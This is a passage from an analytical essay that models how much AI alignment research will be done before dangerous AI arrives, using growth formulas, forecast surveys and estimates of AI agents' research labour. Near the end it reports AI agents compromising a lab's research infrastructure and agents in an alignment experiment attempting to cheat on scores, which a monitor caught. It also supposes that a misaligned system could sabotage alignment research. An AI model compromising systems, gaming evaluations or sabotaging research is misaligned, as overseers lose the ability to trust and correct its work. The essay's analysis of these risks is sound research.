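where K is the ceiling, N(0) the starting number and r the growth rate the field would have if it were tiny compared with the ceiling. The yearly increase is largest when the field reaches half of K. After that the field keeps growing, but by fewer people each year.

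The next table uses invented ceilings. Every curve starts at 620 FTEs in 2025, with r set so that the curve initially grows at 25% a year.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1,892 | 1,784 | 1,546 |
| 2035 | 5,774 | 4,164 | 2,438 |
| 2040 | 17,622 | 7,009 | 2,840 |

In 2030 even the low ceiling reduces the projected workforce by only 18%, which is less than the uncertainty in the starting count. By 2040 the exponential projection is six times higher than the one with the low ceiling. A modeller who expects dangerous AI within five years can therefore ignore the ceiling, but one who expects it in fifteen has to choose a value for it. The headcounts are of little use in making that choice, because the apparent slowdown since 2022 may not be real and a field far below its ceiling grows almost exactly like one without a ceiling.

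Budgets are a better guide. At $500,000 per researcher, a workforce of 3,000 costs $1.5 billion a year, slightly less than the 2026 total in Manifund's table, much of which pays for other things. A workforce of 10,000 would cost $5 billion a year, which is possible if Anthropic's shareholders keep their promises and favour AI safety. The 17,622 researchers in the exponential projection would cost about $8.8 billion a year, and a modeller who projects that many should be able to name the employers who would hire them.

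## Adding up the effort done by the arrival date

A catastrophe model uses cumulative effort, not the size of the workforce in a given year. If the growth rate is constant, a short formula gives the total.

### The formula

Let L be the number of FTEs now and g the annual growth rate. The continuous growth rate is r = ln(1 + g), which describes a field that people join steadily through the year instead of all at once in January. After t years the workforce is L × e^(rt). The effort from now until T years ahead is the area under that curve:

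new effort = ∫₀ᵀ L e^(rt) dt = (L/r) × (e^(rT) − 1)

If the field also grew at this rate in the past, the area under the curve up to now is L/r. Adding it gives a simpler expression:

total effort = (L/r) × e^(rT)

Each year of delay multiplies the total by e^r, which equals one plus the annual growth rate g. At 21% growth, a year's delay adds 21% to all the alignment work done before it, whether the delay comes in 2027 or 2044.

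The formula gives slightly higher totals than adding up whole years, because it counts people hired in June from June onward. For the hypothetical workforce that starts at 100 researchers, the formula gives 836 researcher-years over five years, compared with 759 from adding up whole years. At 21% growth, the gap is always about 10%.

With 600 FTEs in 2025 and 21% growth, r is 0.1906 and L/r is about 3,150. The table treats each date as a whole number of years after 2025.

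| Arrival date | Workforce that year | Researcher-years since 2025 | Total, with past work on the same curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 880 | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| 2028 | 1,060 | 2,400 | 5,600 |
| 2030 | 1,560 | 5,000 | 8,200 |
| 2035 | 4,040 | 18,000 | 21,200 |
| 2040 | 10,500 | 51,800 | 54,900 |
| 2045 | 27,200 | 139,300 | 142,500 |

Half of the total always falls in the last doubling time. If dangerous AI arrives in 2035, researchers will have done half of all alignment work since about the middle of 2031.

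At 21% growth a year, moving the arrival date from 2028 to 2035 multiplies the total effort by 1.21^7, or 3.8. The number of researchers cancels out of this ratio, so for a given delay it depends only on the growth rate. The next table adds the low and central rates for projecting forward (15% and 25%) and two rates for 2020 to 2025 (32% from the constant rule and 64% from comparing 600 with Vox's figure of 50).

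| Annual growth | Total by 2028 | Total by 2035 | Total by 2045 | 2035 total ÷ 2028 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6,500 | 17,400 | 70,300 | 2.7 |
| 21% | 5,600 | 21,200 | 142,500 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 5,300 | 25,000 | 233,200 | 4.8 |
| 32% | 5,000 | 34,700 | 557,400 | 7.0 |
| 64% | 5,400 | 170,700 | 24 million | 32 |

The last row requires nearly 12 million alignment researchers in 2045.

Similar arithmetic appears in debates about which arrival dates people should plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One argument for giving weight to the later dates is that money, researchers and knowledge compound before then. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year and thinks a similar pace could plausibly continue for another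 10 to 20 years. Between 2027 and 2045, those rates would multiply the total by 5.6 to 55. Forethought adds that a movement can fizzle out or lose its money over such a long period, and suggests allowing for this in the growth rate. This risk is a good reason to use a lower rate for a twenty-year projection than for a three-year one.

### How much the past work counts

In the 2028 column of the table of growth rates, 15% growth gives a larger total than 35% growth would (about 4,900), although faster growth ought to mean more work. This happens because the calculation assumes the field grew at the same rate in the past. A field that reached 600 people slowly must have been fairly large for a long time, so the formula gives 4,300 researcher-years before 2025 at 15% growth, but only 1,200 at 64%.

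Future growth can't change the work done before 2025, so it is better to estimate that work from the counts. The straight-line rule gave 22 researchers in 2015 and 70 in 2020, and McAleese counted 277 in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Assuming steady growth between those years, the field did about 210 researcher-years of work from 2015 to 2020, 300 from 2020 to 2022 and 1,250 from 2022 to 2025. It did another 95 or so before 2015, if growth then matched the next five years. The total is about 1,900, well below the 3,150 on the 21% curve, and two thirds of it dates from after 2022. With this figure for past work, moving the arrival date from 2028 to 2035 multiplies the total work done by arrival by 4.6 instead of 3.8.

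Some of the early work may also be obsolete, because researchers did much of it before anyone had built a capable language model. A modeller might therefore count only work since 2025. The totals are then 2,400 by 2028 and 18,000 by 2035, and the ratio rises to 7.4. Discarding old work makes extra time look more valuable because the old work is a larger share of the 2028 total than of the 2035 total.

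This could happen again. Forethought considers it possible that, if automation takes until 2035, the current approach to building AI will hit its limits first. If a new approach replaced it in 2030 and made all earlier alignment work useless, the total by 2035 would be 21,200 − 8,200 = 13,000. A later arrival date therefore adds less effort than the formula implies if the delay comes from a change in technology.

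Gradual obsolescence works differently. Suppose that existing work loses 10% of its value every year. The continuous rate of decay is d = −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and the value of all the work at the arrival date is

(L / (r + d)) × e^(rT)

This is 36% lower than before at every date, so the ratio between 2035 and 2028 is still 3.8. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether old work fades slowly or becomes worthless all at once. Nobody has measured either effect, but complete obsolescence seems too strong an assumption, since the people who did the early work trained many of those who came later.

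### Growth that levels off

If the workforce follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of K researchers, and past work lies on the same curve, the total becomes

total effort = (K/r) × ln(1 + L × e^(rT) / (K − L))

where r is now the growth rate of a field far below its ceiling. The next table sets r so that every curve grows at 21% a year in 2025, and uses the same two invented ceilings as before.

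| Ceiling | Total by 2028 | Total by 2035 | Total by 2045 | 2035 ÷ 2028 | 2045 ÷ 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,600 | 21,200 | 142,500 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | 19,500 | 76,200 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 5,200 | 16,500 | 43,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Before 2035, the ceiling affects the total less than it affects the size of the workforce, because the total includes the earlier years, when the curves were close together. Later, the ceiling reduces the value of a delay. A field at its ceiling of 3,000 researchers adds at most 3,000 researcher-years a year, however much work it has already done, so a one-year delay in 2045 adds about 7% to the total, compared with 21% without the ceiling.

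### What forecasters mean by arrival

Forecasters of advanced AI often give dates for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the first system with a given capability, the takeover of AI research by AI, visible control of the world by AI, and the deaths of everyone. The most relevant of these for cumulative effort is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Most published forecasts date a capability instead, so a modeller must also guess the time between the two.

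The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is particularly unhelpful without a definition. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. If a model had used their statements to set the arrival date, its count would have stopped at about 3,800 researcher-years.

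Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

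These dates were based mainly on a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. This disagreement hardly matters for cumulative effort, because a difference of 1.4 years changes the total by about 30%.

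The group's dates have moved a long way in a short time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is a lower bar, at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a simple way to date it. They define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, thought that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20:

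log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date would be November 2027. With Brendan Halstead's settings, the full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. This felt too confident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. These forecasts need wide ranges because they can change a lot within months. Less than three months later, METR published a speed-up that even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

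Others accept METR's findings but not the dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence late usually think something else will hold it up, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, which METR did not study. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI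 within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives much later dates. In spring 2026 the institute asked AI experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

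These dates assume that the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the median without that assumption is nearer 2057.

The panel may also be underestimating the speed of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A good rule would have been to expect what the leaders promised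 in six months to take six to eighteen. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's forecast gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035, though the correction may not work for forecasts made years ahead.

### Choosing a range of dates

For a model built in late 2026, a reasonable choice is a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. Arrival here means AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. The first figure is lower than the AI Futures Project's 35–65% because Tadepalli's objection is serious and because governments or companies may slow development. The last figure gives the panel some weight, but less than if its members had a better record on recent progress. These figures are judgements, and anyone who disagrees can find the effort for other dates in the first table.

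A forecast that assumes no slowdown must account for one separately. If companies paused for a year just before a 2027 arrival while alignment researchers kept working, the total would rise from 4,600 to 5,600.

The range is lopsided, with three years between the lower quartile and the median and ten between the median and the upper quartile. This is normal for arrival dates. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that computing power and the human workforce grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the later part of the distribution over more years. The most likely single year therefore comes before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it and that their medians were somewhat later. A modeller who took 2027 as their median would have stopped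 adding up research effort too early.

### Averaging over an uncertain date

Taking the logarithm of the total shows what an uncertain date does:

ln(total effort) = ln(L/r) + rT

Only the arrival date T is uncertain here, so the spread in the natural logarithm of effort is the growth rate r times the spread in years. Moving arrival from 2027 to 2040 adds 0.1906 × 13 = 2.48 to the logarithm, which multiplies effort by about 12, from 4,600 researcher-years to 54,900. The expert panel's quartiles are 26 years apart, so effort differs between them by a factor of 142. If the workforce is capped at 10,000 researchers, that factor falls to about 7.

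Total effort rises with the arrival date, so the median effort is the effort done by the median date, about 8,200 researcher-years by 2030. If the probability of arrival is 25% for 2027, 50% for 2030 and 25% for 2040, the mean effort is about 19,000 researcher-years, more than twice the median. If T followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s years, the mean would be e^(r²s²/2) times the median, or 6.2 times when s is ten years.

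Even a small probability of a very late arrival date makes the mean useless. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2040 to 2100 raises the mean from 19,000 to about 51 million researcher-years. Nearly all of that total comes from a scenario with 970 million alignment researchers.

Under some common distributions of the arrival date, the mean effort done by that date is infinite. Suppose that dangerous AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is 10%, each year is 10% less likely to be the arrival year than the year before, but the total effort done by then is 21% higher. The product of the probability and the effort therefore grows by about 9% a year, and the mean, which is the sum of these products over all years, is infinite. If effort grows at 21% a year, the mean is infinite for any yearly chance below about 17%.

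Many modellers use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, because it rules out negative waiting times and has a long right tail. With this distribution, the mean effort done by the arrival date is infinite for every positive growth rate, because far enough into the tail each further year is almost as probable as the one before, while effort keeps rising by a fixed percentage. The problem is easy to miss in a computer simulation, because any finite set of random draws has a finite average. That average depends mostly on the latest date drawn, and more draws tend to raise it.

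Capping the workforce at K fixes this, because effort then rises by at most K a year, so its mean is finite whenever the mean arrival date is. But the result depends heavily on K, which is a guess. It is better to report the median and a range, and to average only after the model has turned effort into a probability, which can't exceed one, so its mean is always finite.

### Errors in the count and errors in the growth rate

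An error in the headcount multiplies total effort by the same factor at every date. If there are 1,200 researchers rather than 600, and the past was undercounted equally, the total doubles. Moving the arrival date later by one doubling time would also double it. Missing half of the researchers therefore has the same effect on the total as setting the arrival date 3.6 years too early at 21% growth, or 2.3 years too early at 35%. The equivalent delay is also shorter if only new work counts, because the total then starts from zero and at first grows by much more than 21% a year. In that case, doubling the headcount for a 2028 arrival has the same effect as a delay of only 1.9 years.

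An error in the growth rate compounds. If a modeller uses 21% and the true rate is 25%, then by 2028 the total new effort after 2025 will be 6% higher than estimated, rising to 24% by 2035 and 65% by 2045. The next table shows, for each of the two inputs, the new effort at the top of the plausible range divided by the new effort at the bottom.

| Input | Range | By 2028 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
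| Headcount in 2025 | 400 to 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Annual growth | 15% to 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 12 |

The headcount and the growth rate matter about equally for an arrival date of 2034. The headcount matters more for earlier dates, and the growth rate matters more for later ones. The arrival date itself matters more than either, since moving it from 2027 to 2040 multiplies new effort by 35.

For someone who expects dangerous AI around 2030, asking the AI companies how many alignment researchers they employ would therefore be more useful than refining the growth rate. The people missing from the 2025 list matter less if dangerous AI is expected in the 2040s, and whether the field can keep growing for another twenty years matters more.

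## When effort surges late or AI systems do the research

The smooth formulas for cumulative effort will fail if many people join the field at once after an alarming event, or if AI systems do much of the research. In both cases, the extra effort would depend mainly on how capable AI has become, so the date would be a poor predictor of it.

### The argument for a late surge

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, introduced the idea that alignment resources might stay low until some future moment and then rise steeply. The trigger might be a terrible accident caused by an AI system, a documented alignment failure that is hard to dismiss, such as a model partly deceiving its developers, or AI coming to account for most of the economy, which would give far more people a reason to pay for controlling it. If the rise is steep enough, over 90% of all alignment resources could be spent in the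 last few years before a catastrophe.

Steady growth already puts most of the effort near the end, but less abruptly than a late surge would. At 21% growth a year, 90% of the total falls in the last 12 years. For 90% to fall in the last two years before a 2028 arrival, about 17,000 people would have to work on alignment in each of those years, more than twice the total staff OpenAI plans to have at the end of 2026. For a 2035 arrival, the number is 65,000, because more work would have been done before the last two years.

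The next table adds invented surges to the curve that starts with 600 FTEs in 2025 and grows at 21%. Each surge lasts for the two years before arrival.

| Surge | Total by 2028 | Total by 2035 | 2035 ÷ 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,600 | 21,200 | 3.8 |
| 20,000 newcomers | 45,600 | 61,200 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 newcomers, three quarters of whose work is wasted | 15,600 | 31,200 | 2.0 |
| Ten newcomers for each existing researcher | 23,300 | 88,300 | 3.8 |

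With 20,000 newcomers, seven extra years add only a third to the total researcher-years. The surge comes when AI reaches some alarming level of capability, so slower AI development delays it. The total then depends mainly on the time between the surge and the arrival of dangerous AI. Delaying both by a year raises the 2028 total by about 1,200 researcher-years, while delaying only the arrival of dangerous AI raises it by about 21,200.

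A cap on computing power might delay the alarm without delaying the danger, if better software let developers reach dangerous capabilities anyway. The cap would then reduce the total alignment research done before those capabilities arrive. In the example, demonstrating a convincing alignment failure six months sooner would add 10,000 researcher-years, far more than the whole field has done so far.

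The arrival date may still matter more than the second row suggests. Forethought expects AI to improve more slowly around a later arrival, which would give governments and donors more time to respond once they see the danger. If the surge lasted one year before a 2028 arrival but four years before a 2035 arrival, the totals would be 25,600 and 101,200, a ratio of 4.0, which is slightly higher than with no surge.

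### Would the newcomers be any use?

Adding researchers doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Many AI researchers who switched to alignment in a hurry would probably contribute little, or spend months rediscovering ideas that others had already tried and dropped. Good records of failed approaches would help, as would subproblems stated clearly enough for an outsider to start on. But someone has to write these before the surge, and few people are paid to prepare for a surge that may not happen.

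Newcomers also need time to train. If they spend the first year of a two-year surge learning, and half of what they do in the second year repeats old work, the surge loses three quarters of its value. The table's third row shows this case. The arrival date matters more there because the steady work before the surge makes up a larger share of the total.

The last row reflects the shortage of supervisors. If each experienced researcher can bring in only a limited number of newcomers, the size of the surge depends on the size of the field when it begins. A late surge then multiplies the earlier growth instead of replacing it, and the ratio returns to 3.8. A modeller who expects a surge therefore has to decide whether the number of existing researchers or something else, such as money, will limit it.

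COVID-19 is a doubtful precedent for the idea that a disaster leads to lasting effort. It was about as obvious as a warning can be, yet it isn't clear that it brought much lasting money or talent into preventing the next pandemic. Still, the pandemic did produce an enormous short-term effort on vaccines, and an alignment surge might need to last only a few years. But vaccine developers had decades of established methods to work from, which alignment researchers lack.

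### ChatGPT and the alarms of 2026

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 offers a partial test, since it made the power of language models obvious to almost everyone. The number of safety papers at the three leading conferences grew nearly eightfold within two years, but McAleese's headcounts of the dedicated workforce grew by only 26–31% a year, an ordinary rate. Some of the new authors were existing AI researchers who had changed topic, which is probably how a surge would begin. A frightening event, such as an accident, might have a stronger effect than the release of an impressive product.

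Something closer to an accident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for such experiments on its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. On 7 August OpenAI restricted those models further, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving computing power to other models.

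An incident can therefore redirect resources within days, but not necessarily to alignment research or for long. The July tests mostly checked new safeguards, and the computing power that the August restrictions freed went back into other training and experiments.

Alarm about AI has since grown. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Donations to AI safety have roughly tripled this year, though growing AI wealth explains at least part of the increase. Nobody has published a full headcount to show whether the workforce has surged too. At 25% annual growth, McAleese's 2025 count of 600 would rise to 750 in 2026 and about 940 in 2027. A count well above those figures, using the same definition as in 2025, would be the first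 good evidence of a surge in people.

### What AI agents can already do

OpenAI's latest detailed figures on how its researchers use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

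AI agents' performance also varies widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a finished model). In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and the amount of poor work they produce.

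These figures cover AI research in general. For alignment, the best evidence is an August 2026 experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, each measured by three to five public tests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to do better on those tests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results with each other but never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept an extra test entirely secret from them.

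The top method improved on the untrained model in the secret test for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose their own methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

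The contest was uneven, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, they found that the agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own research direction as in 30 that started from a human researcher's idea.

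The agents also occasionally cheated. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods. In most of these attempts, the agent retrained the same model to get a lucky score. None became a reported result, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Everything in this experiment had a score, but much alignment research has none, particularly work on the failures of systems that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge such work before anyone does it. They had a model write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised the ratings. The study kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which the raters felt confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five.

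On these relatively clear cases, human researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The results do suggest that being strong at other tasks didn't make these models good judges of safety research.

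### Converting AI labour into researcher-years

To include AI systems in cumulative effort, a modeller has to express the systems' work in researcher-years. The published figures can be used to do this in at least four ways, which give very different answers.

Running time is the simplest measure of AI labor. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At that rate, each human researcher-year comes with 5.7 agent-years. But this measure counts failed and abandoned work in full. It can also understate what agents contribute, since an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person hours.

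Estimating from cost gives a lower figure. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A researcher who costs $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day, so that much AI is worth 1.2 researchers if the company gets value for money at those prices.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives an even lower figure. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% must produce as much with agents as the full team would without them. Each remaining person then produces 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as much, so the agents add the equivalent of 0.67 of a researcher for each one who stays.

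The last method estimates AI labour from the pace of progress. If AI alone multiplies Anthropic's pace by 1.7, as Lifland and his co-authors calculated from METR's report, it adds the equivalent of 0.7 researchers for each human researcher. This may be too low, because doubling a team usually less than doubles its progress. The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

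| Method | AI researcher-years per human researcher-year |
|---|---|
| Running time | 5.7 |
| Cost at list prices | 1.2 |
| Pace of progress | 0.7 |
| Survey of what people would trade | 0.7 |

A value of about 1 is a sensible starting point for late 2026, and the alignment experiment loosely supports it. Five agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, or 32 agent-hours per failure. The 28 people had up to eight hours each and spent at most 32 hours per failure. The true value for the whole alignment field could be lower, because researchers outside the big companies have much less computing power. A MATS fellow's weekly computing budget is less than the median OpenAI researcher uses in a day.

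Money limits AI labour less than it limits hiring people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic puts the cost at $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or $22 an hour including model training. At that rate, a 2,000-hour working year costs $44,000, less than a tenth of the cost of a human researcher. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone.

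### When AI labour overtakes the human total

Suppose that in 2026 AI systems do one researcher-year of alignment work for every human researcher-year, and that the amount doubles every six months. That is slow compared with the recent growth in AI use. OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 in October. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. But useful work has probably grown more slowly than use.

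With 21% growth from 600 people in 2025, there are 726 human researchers in 2026, so AI labour also starts at 726 researcher-years a year. The AI work done t years later is

AI effort = (726 / 1.386) × (4^t − 1)

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, the factor by which AI labour grows each year. After one year the AI systems have done about 1,600 researcher-years and after two years 7,900. People will have done 5,600 by then, counting all their past work. AI labour overtakes everything that human researchers have ever done after about 21 months.

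By 2030 the AI systems would have contributed 134,000 researcher-years, compared with 8,200 from people. If the AI figure were right, a modeller could ignore the human headcount.

An estimate that uses a single multiplier is probably far too high, because it assumes that AI speeds up every part of research equally. Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether a result means what it seems to mean. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents produced in August, and people had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

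If people must do a share j of the work themselves, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j)/s)

If j is 30%, making the rest of the work ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of 2.7, and making it a hundred times faster raises that factor only to 3.3. No number of agents can raise the field's output above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times what people would do alone. The next table applies this ceiling to the same example.

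| Arrival date | People alone | All AI labour counted in full | People must do 30% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| 2028 | 5,600 | 13,400 | 9,300 |
| 2030 | 8,200 | 142,000 | 17,900 |

The ceiling hardly matters for arrival in 2027. By 2030 it reduces the total by a factor of eight, and most of the AI labour is wasted because people can't direct or check it. The number of human researchers also matters again, because once the ceiling applies, each additional person allows 3.3 times as much research.

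The strongest evidence against a ceiling is that human guidance didn't help the agents in Chen's experiment. When every attempt has a score, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying 150 methods and keeping the best. This works for failures that researchers already know how to measure, but not for those that nobody has noticed or those that appear only after days of independent work and take many expensive runs to observe. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

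A modeller should separate these kinds of work. The multiplier can be high for research on measurable failures, but it should be much lower for research on aligning systems more capable than people until models can evaluate that research about as well as experienced researchers do. AI labour could even do harm in this second area. If a misaligned system did the research and people couldn't reliably check it, its mistakes or sabotage could leave them more confident in a method that doesn't work.

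The arrival date also needs adjusting, since the same agents speed up the development of more dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project's early dates already include this effect. But a date of 2050 from the expert panel is hard to reconcile with the assumption that AI labour will double every six months. AI that did nearly all alignment research by 2030 would probably be doing nearly all capabilities research as well.

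A model built now could reasonably assume that people must do between 10% and 50% of the work. With arrival in 2030, the total would then be between 12,500 and 39,000 researcher-years. Nobody has measured this share, yet varying it changes the total by a factor of three, which is more than varying the headcount across its whole plausible range does.

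## Turning effort into a probability of catastrophe

To turn a total of 8,200 researcher-years by 2030 into a probability of catastrophe, a modeller has to choose a response function. Four kinds are in use. Risk can fall by the same number of percentage points every year, fall by the same proportion whenever total effort doubles, follow an S-shaped curve, or depend on whether researchers finish a fixed amount of work in time. Nobody has tested any of these against real outcomes, and the effect of headcount on the estimated risk depends on which one the modeller chooses.

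### A straight line

McAleese's rule is the simplest. It puts the risk at 50% in 2022 and lowers it by one percentage point a year. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, he reasoned that the risk from a superintelligence could be 90% or higher with no alignment research. For the lower limit, he used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for this century, which assumes that people will make a serious effort to reduce the risk. Only a little of that effort had happened by 2022, so he chose 50%, a number between the two limits.

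Ord's estimate would be a poor starting point for a catastrophe model because it already includes the effect of future safety research. A modeller who began at his 10% and then subtracted that effect would count the research twice. The model has to start from the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence were created today.

McAleese needed only rough numbers because he was comparing AI with other threats to humanity. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes carry a total existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Delaying superintelligence by a year therefore adds about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk and removes about one point of AI risk. Delay would still reduce total risk if his one-point estimate were ten times too high. But in a catastrophe model, an error of that size would change the risk in 2035 from 37% to 48.7%.

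He also argues that even if progress is unpredictable, its average rate will be linear. Any decline measured between two dates has a linear average, so this is no reason to expect the next ten years to match the last ten.

### A fixed cut for each doubling

The rule that each doubling of effort cuts risk by a fixed proportion began as a reader's comment on a 2022 estimate of the value of a career in AI safety. The estimate gave the alignment community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided that 10% by the expected number of researchers to find what each one contributes. The reader pointed out that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, so one more researcher adds less than the average. The reader proposed spreading the possible benefit over doublings of cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, and suggested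 that each doubling might cut the risk by 5–10%.

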